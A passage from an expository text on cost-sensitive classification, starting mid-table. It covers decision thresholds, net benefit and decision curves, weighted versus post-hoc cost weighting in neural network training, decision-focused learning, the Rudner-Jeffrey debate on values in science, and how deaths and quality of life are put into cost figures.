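| Treat everyone | 0 | 990 | 1% | 990 |
| Treat no one | 10 | 0 | 99% | 990 |

Model A is far more accurate than model B, but it does about two and a half times as much harm. The hospital can conclude that B is better without being sure of the figure of 99. Model A's total harm is 5 times that of a missed case and model B's is 200 times that of a false alarm, so B is better whenever a missed case is more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 60 and someone who thinks it is 500 can agree to use model B.

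### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors often cannot say how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed cancer. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, which applies a method from Vickers and Elkin (2006) to breast radiotherapy, calls the harms of the two errors impossible to measure in most applications. The method, introduced in *Decision curve analysis*, starts from the threshold instead. A doctor or patient may be able to say how probable cancer would have to be before they wanted a biopsy, and Elkan's formula then gives the ratio of costs. Someone who answers 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

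For a threshold t and n patients, of whom TP are true positives (ill patients the model identifies) and FP are false positives, the formula is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Each ill patient found counts as 1, and each false alarm subtracts t/(1 − t), which at a threshold of 0.01 is 1/99. The two models then score:

- Model A: 5/1,000 − 0 = 0.005
- Model B: 10/1,000 − (200/1,000) × (1/99) ≈ 0.008

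The difference of 0.003 is equivalent to finding three more cases per 1,000 patients without any extra false alarms. A perfect model would score 0.010, the share of patients who are ill. Treating no one always scores zero, and treating everyone also scores zero here because the share of ill patients equals the threshold.

For a fixed set of patients and a fixed threshold, net benefit contains the same information as the total cost. It equals the share of patients who are ill minus the total cost divided by 99,000 (99 times the 1,000 patients), so it ranks the models in the same order. Its practical advantage is that researchers can calculate it from the test data and a threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. If model B raised the same 200 false alarms at a threshold of 10%, its net benefit would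 be about −0.012, and the hospital would do better to treat no one. A model that outputs probabilities would normally raise fewer alarms at the higher threshold, and the curve reflects this.

Weighting errors differently makes it possible to choose between models when the usual statistics disagree. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One was better at distinguishing men with cancer from men without it, with an area under the curve of 0.67 against 0.61, but it was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist can't tell from either fact whether using the model would do more good than harm.

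Decision curve analysis has become common in medical research. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) reports that a PubMed search for 2022 found more than 1,500 papers using the phrase. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 performance measures and lists a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, among the few results that researchers should always report.

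A recent example is *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, which tested a classifier on 569 breast samples from a public dataset. A positive result would send the sample to an expert or lead to a tissue test. The developers chose in advance to examine thresholds from 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold counts a missed cancer as equal to 19 unnecessary referrals, and a 30% threshold counts it as equal to about 2.3. Over most of this range, the classifier had a higher net benefit than referring every sample or none. This estimate comes from one dataset, and no patient's treatment depended on it. Results can also worsen when a model is used on new patients. In *Development and validation of a risk prediction model*, a model that predicts when intravenous catheters will fail had a negative net benefit at the highest thresholds in the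 external validation group.

The choice of thresholds can also be criticized. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates its model at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, partly because they exceed the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%. But Elkan's formula doesn't include the bleeding rate. If the response to an alarm is only closer observation, a threshold of 1% might be reasonable.

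Millard and Flach (2025), in *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts*, raise two further problems, the first of which is calibration. A decision curve applies the threshold to the model's output probabilities, so a model that ranks patients well can look useless because its probabilities are too high or too low. They suggest adding a second curve that shows the net benefit the model could reach after recalibration. In their simulated example, the gap between the curves was substantial at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6.

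They also argue that readers cannot compare differences in net benefit across thresholds. Take 100 patients, half of them ill. At a threshold of 0.1, an improved model detects ten more ill patients, and its net benefit rises by 0.1. At a threshold of 0.9, where a false alarm costs more than a missed illness, it avoids ten more false alarms, and its net benefit rises by 0.9. Millard and Flach prefer a scale on which the costs of the two errors always add up to 2, which makes these improvements equal.

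Whether they are equal depends on why the thresholds differ. If a missed case is equally bad for everyone and people differ only in how much they dread treatment, it makes sense to keep the value of a found case fixed, as net benefit does. A ratio of costs cannot settle this, because it omits their absolute size. Millard and Flach acknowledge that their example is extreme and that the discrepancy is smaller at the low thresholds common in medicine.

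They also warn that two models with equal net benefit may treat very different numbers of patients. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* therefore reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds, so readers can apply their own weights.

### The costs implied by accuracy and square loss

Researchers who report only accuracy are assigning the same cost to both kinds of error. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with prostate cancer, where a missed case may lead to death and unnecessary treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. If treatment is equally harmful to every man who receives it, a decision threshold of one half implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. Few patients would agree with that, and they would differ on what the ratio should be.

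Researchers still often use accuracy despite Wagstaff's criticism. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, including the one she had surveyed. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at that conference and at another on fairness and accountability, with a share above 50%.

Square loss also implies costs. Suppose doctors' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and use Millard and Flach's scale, on which a doctor with threshold t assigns a cost of 2t to a false alarm and 2(1 − t) to a missed case. If the model gives an ill patient a probability of 0.20, every doctor with a threshold above 0.20 will miss the case. The average cost over all the doctors is the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0.20 to 1, which is 0.8², or 0.64, the same as the square loss for that prediction. The same holds for healthy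 patients, so average square loss, which forecasters call the Brier score, is a model's average cost over all possible thresholds.

Half of these imaginary doctors think a false alarm is worse than a missed case, which is absurd for pneumonia. The averaging also explains why square loss penalised a harmless overestimate so much more than a dangerous underestimate. Predicting 0.40 instead of 0.20 changes the decision of every doctor with a threshold between those values. Predicting 0.005 instead of 0.02 affects only doctors with thresholds in that much narrower range, even though it contains 0.01, the threshold that matters for these patients.

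Log loss averages over the same thresholds but gives more weight to the extremes. In Flores and colleagues' formula, a threshold of 0.01 has about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. They also derive versions of both losses that evaluate models over a limited range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. These address Assel and colleagues' 2017 objection that the Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would consider.

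### Costs that differ from case to case

So far every missed case has had the same cost. Elkan's credit card example shows why a single table of fixed costs may not be enough, since costs can vary with the size of the payment. He supposes that a bank loses m dollars if it approves a fraudulent payment of m dollars, and earns 0.02m if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer.

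Comparing the expected values of the two actions, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above

(20 + 0.02m) / (40 + 1.02m)

The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 23%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%. If both payments have a 10% probability of fraud, the bank should approve the small one and refuse the large one, which it couldn't do with a single threshold.

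The bank therefore needs a loss of the form L(x, h(x), y). C_FP and C_FN in the cost table become functions of x, and each case has its own threshold. Varshney's spam filter works the same way. Suppose that letting a spam message through costs 1, blocking a newsletter costs 4 and blocking an urgent message from one's boss costs 999. The filter should block a suspected newsletter when the probability of spam is above 80%, but block a message that appears to come from the boss only when the probability is above 99.9%.

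A bank knows the size of a payment, but a spam filter has to estimate how important a message is. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001), Elkan summarises joint work with Zadrozny on this problem, where developers need to estimate both the cost and the probability for a new case. The cost estimate can be wrong even if the spam probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and a filter that underestimates the importance of a message may block it as a result.

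In medicine, including x also requires choosing what to count as harm. A frail 80-year-old may be more likely to die of untreated pneumonia than a healthy 25-year-old, but the 25-year-old would lose more years of life by dying. A cost function based on deaths could therefore give the older patient the lower threshold, while one based on years of life lost could give it to the younger patient.

Some relevant differences between patients, such as their preferences, don't appear in features like a chest X-ray or a blood test. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that how people weigh false positives against false negatives is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. Two men with the same scan and the same probability of prostate cancer may reasonably make different choices because one is more afraid of the cancer and the other of the treatment. One solution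 is for the model to supply a calibrated probability and for each patient to supply the threshold, but this works only if someone asks patients about their preferences.

### Whose costs count

People may also disagree about the costs of a decision because it affects them differently. Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss a project that used application forms to decide which poor people in rural India would get loans for solar panels. The lender wants to approve applicants who are likely to repay. Applicants want approval whether or not they are likely to repay. Society wants the system to treat groups fairly, including groups defined by gender or religion. Only the lender's view matches the usual loss function, which penalises wrong predictions and rewards correct ones.

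For a loan applicant, a correct refusal is as bad as a mistaken one. Elkan requires a wrong decision to cost more than a right one, both when the applicant would repay and when they would default. The applicant's cost table fails this test because refusal is worse for them in both cases, so the best policy under that table is to approve everyone without making predictions. This may overstate the conflict, since a borrower who defaults can also suffer from the debt.

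A loss function can combine the bank's interests with the applicant's, but the resulting decisions depend on how much weight each gets. With the German credit costs, a bank refuses applicants whose probability of default is above one in six. Suppose a regulator adds a cost of 4 for the applicant whenever the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. That error now costs 5, the same as lending to someone who defaults, so the threshold rises to one half. The bank would refuse an applicant with a predicted 30% probability of default under the original costs but approve them under the new ones.

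Society's concern with fairness is harder to put into a table. In the Indian data, an applicant's surname was a strong indicator of religion and caste. Including it raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. Removing it would not guarantee fairness, because other features may be correlated with it. If a table gives every mistaken refusal the same cost, twenty of them add up to the same total whether they are spread across the population or all fall on one caste.

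Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore propose a limit in addition to the loss. They require the expected harm in a protected group, measured by L(x, h(x), y), to be at most 5/4 of the expected harm in everyone else. As printed, however, their formula adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group made up a tenth of applicants, a model could harm its members more than 11 times as much on average as other people and still meet the limit. Dividing each total by the size of its group would correct this.

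## Whether to apply the costs in training or afterwards

Suppose a hospital has settled on the 99-to-1 ratio for pneumonia. Its developers can use weighted training, in which the loss on every ill patient counts 99 times as much as the loss on a healthy one. Or they can weight afterwards, by training the classifier on an unweighted loss and applying the ratio to its finished probabilities. Varshney's wish to encode society's values in the loss suggests weighted training, and many developers work this way. But Autor and colleagues found in their experiments that models did worse by the human objective when it shaped what they learned. They call the opposite assumption, which lies behind weighted training, the "aligned learning premise".

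With a perfect model, the choice would make no difference. Let q be the probability that a patient is ill, given everything the model has learned from the image. Let w be the weight on ill patients and 1 − w the weight on healthy ones, so that w = 0.99 gives the ratio of 99 to 1. If the model outputs p, its expected weighted log loss is

−wq log p − (1 − w)(1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + (1 − w)(1 − q))

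The weights multiply the odds of illness by 99. A patient with q = 0.01 gets an output of p = 0.5, so acting on outputs above one half is the same as acting on probabilities above 1%. The developers can also recover q from p. Both methods therefore lead to the same treatment for the same q, and one method can do better than the other only if the model learns a more informative q with it.

### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

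Autor and colleagues tested this on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or no finding. They trained a 121-layer neural network on 70% of the images to tell the conditions apart. In separate experiments, they gave pneumonia and each of three other conditions 99 times the weight of any other class. They note that such a ratio could reflect either the danger of missing pneumonia or its rarity in the data. In another experiment, they weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. They also trained a different kind of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, and emphasised the class hardest to recognise in each.

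They ran every version five times and scored both methods on the same two measures. One was the weighted log loss on the test images, which is the quantity that weighted training tries to minimise. The other was classification utility, which credits each correct final classification with the weight of its class. The averages were:

| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighting afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, weighting afterwards |
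|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

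Weighting afterwards had a lower average loss than weighted training in every row. For pneumonia, the average was about 7% lower, and the worst of the five runs with weighting afterwards (0.755) was better than the best run of weighted training (0.796). The two sets of runs overlapped only for infiltration.

The gains in utility were smaller, and cardiomegaly and infiltration showed no average gain. This is unsurprising, because a better probability changes the final classification only if it crosses a threshold. The utility figures are also noisy. Pneumonia has a frequency of 0.003, so the test set contains only about 55 images of it, and a few of them can noticeably shift the result when each counts 99 times.

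The comparison has some weaknesses. For each run, Autor and colleagues report the best result on the test images at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they are. For pneumonia, though, weighting afterwards did better at every stage. The researchers also did not recalibrate the weighted model's outputs, so some of its higher loss could come from poor calibration, which the developers could fix, rather than from having learned less about pneumonia.

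The unweighted model did well only after correction. When Autor and colleagues scored its raw predictions for pneumonia, the weighted model did clearly better on both measures. A hospital that trained without weights and then forgot to apply the costs would have been better off with weighted training.

The advantage may also be small for a hospital that only wants a yes-or-no answer about pneumonia. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied that simpler task and found a difference in the same direction that was statistically significant but economically small. They suspect the problem grows with the number of classes.

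### How heavy weights can discourage learning

Autor and colleagues explain their results with the formula for p. Heavy weights push most predictions towards 1. A patient with q = 0.20 gets an output of 0.961, and a patient with q = 0.40 gets 0.985. Because these outputs are almost the same, learning to distinguish the two patients reduces the model's loss very little.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a model can't tell a group of patients apart and gives them all a 30% probability of illness. With more training, it could learn that the probability is 20% for half of them and 40% for the other half. The table shows how much this would reduce the average loss, with weights that add up to 1 in both columns. It also shows the reduction for a group at 1% that the model could separate into halves at 0.2% and 1.8%.

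| What the model learns | Fall in loss, equal weights | Fall in loss, 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| To separate 30% into 20% and 40% | 0.0121 | 0.0008 |
| To separate 1% into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |

With 99-to-1 weights, the reward for separating the 30% group is about fifteen times smaller. Multiplying all the weights by fifteen would not restore it in practice, because the developers would then have to use smaller gradient descent steps to keep training stable.

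The second row complicates the explanation. For patients near 1%, the weights slightly increase the reward for learning, and these are the only patients in the table for whom learning changes the decision. At 99 to 1, a doctor should treat patients at 20%, 40% and even 1.8%, but send home those at 0.2%. Weighted training did not do better in Autor and colleagues' experiments, even though it concentrates on the distinctions that matter. They acknowledge that the weights strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could work better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Perhaps a network has to learn the cruder signs of pneumonia, which separate 20% from 40%, before it can learn the subtle ones.

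Statistical noise is another possible cause. About 190 of the training images, or 0.3%, show pneumonia, but weighting them 99 to 1 gives them 23% of the total weight, so accidental features of those few images have much more influence on the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related result from regression analysis, that unweighted estimates are more precise when the data are equally noisy throughout. They object that if this were the explanation, unweighted training would win even without the correction. But uncorrected predictions are on the wrong scale for a 99-to-1 loss, however much the model has learned, so their failure doesn't rule out noise. Whichever cause is right, the developers would do better to leave the weights out of training.

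### Weights that wear off

Weights can also fail by having hardly any effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They used 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights clearly changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared.

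By that point in training, changing the weighting affected the networks' predictions about as little as changing their random starting points. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote among nine networks for each of 17 weightings. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases.

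Weighting some errors more heavily in the loss matters only when a model has to make trade-offs. A straight line through overlapping groups of patients must misclassify some of them, and the weights determine which ones. A large network can often classify every training image correctly, so it can bring the loss on all of them close to zero, whether an image counts once or 256 times. Byrd and Lipton took the idea from earlier proofs about simpler, linear networks. If such a network can separate the classes perfectly, continued training moves its boundary towards the one with the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so counting some of them more heavily doesn't move it.

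Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained the fading. Two common techniques restored part of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments: a penalty on large values of the network's adjustable numbers, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had no such effect. Byrd and Lipton find relying on these techniques unsatisfactory, because a developer who wanted a 99-to-1 ratio would have to adjust an apparently unrelated setting to get it. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also concludes that the size of the restored effect depends on parameters unrelated to the weights.

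So a weight of 99 in the hospital's training code does not guarantee a classifier that treats missed cases as 99 times as bad. The weights still had an effect in the X-ray experiments of Autor and colleagues, where weighted training beat the raw predictions from unweighted training. Their network used batch normalisation, and its best results came within the first ten passes through the data.

Byrd and Lipton did not test applying the costs after training, so their results are evidence against weighted training but don't show that the alternative is better. Long training can harm the alternative too, by making the predicted probabilities worse. Byrd and Lipton point out that after a network has fitted all its training examples, its log loss on new cases often starts to rise even while its classifications keep improving. The developers would then need to recalibrate the probabilities before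 applying a threshold of 1%.

### Comparing weighted training with a proper rival

Studies of weighted training often compare it with an ordinary model that classifies a case as positive when its probability is above one half. This is a weak baseline because it ignores the costs. A better test would set the ordinary model's threshold according to the costs.

Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022), in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, ran both comparisons on nine public business datasets about fraud, marketing, lost customers and credit. The costs varied from case to case. In the fraud data, for instance, an investigation cost 10 and a missed fraud cost the amount of the payment. They trained each type of model on ordinary log loss, on log loss weighted by these costs, and directly on the expected cost of its decisions. Their measure was savings, where 1 is a perfect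 model and 0 is the cheaper of two blanket policies, accepting every case or rejecting every case. Some of the averages were:

| Model and training | Threshold of one half | Threshold from each case's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, unweighted | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Neural network, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Logistic regression, unweighted | 0.06 | 0.36 |
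| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With a threshold of one half, weighted training more than tripled the neural network's savings, but with a suitable threshold the unweighted network did just as well, at 0.41 against 0.40. Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that the choice of threshold matters more than the choice of training loss. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, also reached 0.41 without costs in training.

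The savings were only 0.13 because the costs were applied twice, once in training and again in the threshold. A weighted model's outputs already include the costs, so they need a threshold of one half. If the hospital applied a 1% threshold to a classifier trained at 99 to 1, it would treat everyone with a true probability above about 1 in 9,800. When Vanderschueren and colleagues recalibrated the weighted network first, its savings with the case-by-case threshold rose to 0.36.

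Logistic regression, the simplest model tested, was the only one that benefited from including costs in training when every version had a suitable threshold. It bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs, so it often cannot represent the true probabilities and will be inaccurate for some cases. Including costs in the loss can shift those inaccuracies to cases where they do less harm. But the gain was only 0.02, and a hospital with enough data could switch to a more flexible model.

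The results of a medical study that seems to favour applying costs in training also look different once the model used for comparison has thresholds. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) began with a network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They then trained a second model on top of it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed. Three dermatologists drew up a table of rewards and penalties for each combination of true and predicted diagnosis, with a heavier penalty for missing melanoma, the deadliest of the seven, than for missing other cancers.

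On 1,511 test images, the share of melanomas that the system recognised rose from 61.4% to 79.5%, and average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.2%. In a study with 89 dermatologists, the share of correct diagnoses was 68.0% without assistance, 75.3% with the original network and 79.9% with the reward-trained model. The share of best treatment decisions was 57.4%, 61.7% and 65.3% respectively.

These comparisons do not include applying the costs after training, because the original network did not use the dermatologists' values at all. Its training loss also gave extra weight to rare diagnoses, which probably distorted its probabilities and would make any threshold applied to them work less well.

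Barata and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a separate part of the study, where they asked 12 dermatologists for both rewards and thresholds. Two gave incomplete answers, so the comparison used the other ten. In the simplest scenario, the only choice was whether to remove a lesion or leave it. Using the original network without thresholds would have led to the removal of 68.4% of melanomas. Adding the experts' thresholds would have raised this to 85.4%, compared with 82.5% for the reward-trained model. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

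A second scenario covered all seven diagnoses and added local treatment as an option. Of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions that needed treatment, the original network mismanaged 21.8%, the reward-trained model 13.4% and the network with thresholds 5.2%. Expert values can therefore greatly improve treatment decisions without retraining. However, the figures leave out unnecessary treatment of harmless lesions, so they do not show which method did least harm overall.

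### Decisions that need more than one probability

The reward-trained model did best in the scenario closest to clinical practice. That scenario involved 524 patients with 7,375 lesions, of which 55 were early melanomas. A doctor could remove, dismiss or monitor each lesion. Removing every suspicious mole would be safe in one sense, but would give some patients many needless operations.

| | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients with more than three harmless lesions removed |
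|---|---|---|
| Original network | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained model also assigned 11 of the remaining melanomas to monitoring, which the experts considered acceptable because these cancers grow slowly. It assigned 3,045 harmless lesions to monitoring as well, so it would have replaced some operations with many follow-up visits.

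Barata and colleagues gave this model information that was not available to the network used with the thresholds. They adjusted the data for each lesion by the average of all the lesions on the same patient, so an unusual mole would stand out. They also trained the model on patients from this dataset, whereas the other network was trained on single images from another collection. The advantage could therefore have come from the comparison between lesions, the more relevant training data or the rewards. A fair test would compare the model with a network that had the same information and training data but produced probabilities, and would apply the experts' thresholds to those probabilities.

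A larger body of research supports applying the costs in training when a decision has many linked parts, such as choosing a route through a road network. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) describes the usual approach, in which a model predicts the travel time on every stretch of road and an algorithm then finds the quickest route. Developers typically train the model on squared error, which doesn't depend on the route the algorithm will choose.

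Suppose an ambulance can take route A, which takes 30 minutes, or route B, which takes 32. One model predicts 20 minutes for A and 22 for B. Its squared errors add up to 200, but the ambulance takes the faster route. Another model predicts 32 minutes for A and 31 for B. Its squared errors add up to only 5, but the ambulance takes the slower route and the patient waits two minutes longer.

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the cost of the resulting decision instead, which would be zero for the first model and two minutes for the second. Like binary loss, this cost stays flat under most small changes to the predictions, so researchers need a surrogate to train on. Schutte, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning through Cost-Sensitive Regression*, report that the methods work well but take a lot of computation, because they often have to solve the whole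 optimisation problem repeatedly during training. They propose a form of cost-sensitive regression to make decision-focused learning practical for larger problems.

Decision-focused learning helps less when the model can predict accurately. If the model learned the true averages of 30 and 32 minutes, the ambulance would take the right route however the developers had trained the model. The approach is easier to justify when several predictions combine to determine one cost. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* constructs examples of this kind in which predicting first and deciding afterwards is worse than decision-focused learning by an unlimited amount, and others in which predicting first is the best possible method.

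The difficulty comes from quantities that vary together. Suppose the delay at a bridge equals the number of cars in the queue multiplied by the seconds each car takes to cross. On half of all days, there are 10 cars and each takes 10 seconds. On the other days there is ice, and 30 cars take 30 seconds each. The delay is therefore either 100 or 900 seconds, and averages 500 seconds. A model that predicts the average of each quantity separately gives 20 cars and 20 seconds per car, which implies a delay of 400 seconds. If a detour always takes 450 seconds, the ambulance will choose the bridge and lose 50 seconds on average.

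A model that gave the probability of an icy day, along with the delay on each kind of day, would lead to the correct average of 500 without any costs in training. But a city has thousands of streets, and no one could realistically estimate the probability of every combination of delays, so training on the final decision may be more practical. *Benchmarking PtO and PnO Methods in the Predictive Combinatorial Optimization Regime* (Geng, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) mentions energy scheduling and advertising budgets as typical uses of these methods. The costs in such problems are usually sums of money that someone can check later, but the costs of injuries and deaths rarely are.

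For a classifier that advises on one patient at a time, the fair comparisons give little reason to put costs in the training loss, because applying them after training worked about as well or better when the model was flexible and the thresholds were suitable. None of these studies tracked what happened to patients, so the evidence concerns costs that researchers or experts had specified in advance.

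### Can the modeller leave the costs to others?

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, scientists cannot accept any hypothesis without judging how bad an error would be. Elkan's formula for the decision threshold expresses the same idea.

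Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who act on it consider the consequences of being wrong. He pointed out that the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions. For example, a mistake about whether a batch of polio vaccine contains live virus matters much more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals. A scientist therefore cannot settle on a single value for how serious an error would be and use it to decide whether to accept the hypothesis.

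Applying the costs after training follows Jeffrey's division of labour, and hospitals with different thresholds can use the same classifier. Barata and colleagues see a disadvantage in their own method, because changing the reward table means retraining the model, while thresholds can change at any time. They included only doctors' preferences, and adapting the model to patients' own preferences would mean retraining it for each patient.

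Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the evidence supports 2%, and someone must decide whether the grounds for accepting it are good enough. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. This may be a good answer for a scientist's own beliefs, but it is less convincing for a trained classifier, whose probabilities depend on many decisions by its developers.

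The X-ray experiments involved several such decisions. Autor and colleagues left out images with more than one disease label, which simplified the task but meant that patients with more than one condition had no influence on the model. They also found that the stage of training with the lowest weighted loss did not always have the highest classification utility, so a developer deciding when to stop training must choose which matters more. Even choosing an unweighted log loss affects which errors an imperfect model makes.

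Developers can consult doctors and patients about which errors to look for when they test a model without also choosing the 99-to-1 ratio. They can leave the threshold to the people who will use the model. Autor and colleagues needed the ratio to show that training without it gave better results. Jeffrey's division of labour is a workable way to organise the decision, even if it does not make the probabilities free of values.

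Keeping the prediction separate from the decision is harder when a machine acts by itself. A car's emergency braking system has a fraction of a second to respond to a possible pedestrian, so it cannot report a probability and wait for someone else to decide whether to brake. The manufacturer or a regulator has to set the threshold beforehand, which means deciding how many unnecessary emergency stops would be as bad as one pedestrian's death.

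## Putting numbers on death and quality of life

A manufacturer setting a braking threshold can start from existing figures. Government economists have compared deaths with lesser harms for decades to decide whether a crash barrier, a pollution limit or a new medicine is worth its cost. Some measure harm in money and others in years of healthy life. Developers can put either kind of figure in a cost matrix, but the choice of unit can change which patients a classifier recommends for treatment.

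### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose a road hazard gives each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, so one death is expected. If each person would pay $1,420 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid that death, without knowing whose it would have been.

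The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Its earlier *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) put the value at $9.1 million for 2012, after a review of empirical studies. The increase reflects only higher prices and incomes.

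Much of the evidence comes from wages. Economists compare jobs that differ in their risk of death and control statistically for education, experience and industry. If workers in one job run an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and earn $1,000 more for it, they are accepting $10 million per expected death. This inference requires workers to know the risk and to have other jobs to choose from. We also learn little from it about children and retired people, who aren't in the data.

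Surveys can cover anyone. Researchers might ask people how much extra they would pay for a car that reduces their risk of dying in a crash. The answers are hypothetical, and they often change too little with the size of the risk. Someone might offer $100 to avoid a risk of 1 in 100,000 but only $150 to avoid one five times as large. The first answer implies that preventing one death is worth $10 million, and the second implies $3 million.

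The same method can cover injuries. US transport analysts value an injury as a fraction of a life, from 0.003 for a minor one to 0.593 for a critical one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops causes a minor injury. The expected harm from each stop is then 0.000003 of a life, so a pedestrian's death is as bad as about 333,000 stops. If braking would certainly save the pedestrian, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds about 3 in a million.

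A car that followed this rule might brake almost constantly, and many drivers would switch the system off. The calculation leaves out that response and the more serious injuries that a rear-end collision can cause. Setting the threshold also requires a value for the harm from a false alarm, which affects the ratio as much as the value of a death does and is often harder to find in official tables.

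The value of a statistical life is also the same regardless of how long or how well the person would otherwise have lived. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods and toys, adopted guidance that set the value for children at twice the value for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for the proposal.

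### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists usually count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which are years of life multiplied by a health score where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a score of 0.8 are worth 8 QALYs. Some scoring systems give negative scores to states that people consider worse than death.

One way to find the score is the standard gamble. An interviewer describes a condition, such as constant breathlessness, and an imaginary treatment that either restores full health or kills the patient immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of success until the interviewee finds taking the gamble and living with the condition equally good. If that chance is 90%, breathlessness scores 0.90, because the gamble is worth 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.

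Another method, the time trade-off, involves no gamble. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years of breathlessness. If the answer is eight, breathlessness scores 8/10, or 0.80.

The same person could easily give both answers. Many people are reluctant to gamble with their lives, so they demand a high chance of success, which raises the score in the standard gamble. The time trade-off score depends on how much people care about distant years. Compared with full health, scores of 0.90 and 0.80 are losses of 0.10 and 0.20, so a cost matrix based on the time trade-off would count breathlessness as twice as harmful as one based on the standard gamble would.

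Interviewing every patient in this way would be impractical, so health services use questionnaires. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses medicines for the National Health Service in England, uses one called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A mathematical model called a value set converts the answers into a single score (NICE, 2026). Until recently, NICE's value set used data from the early 1990s.

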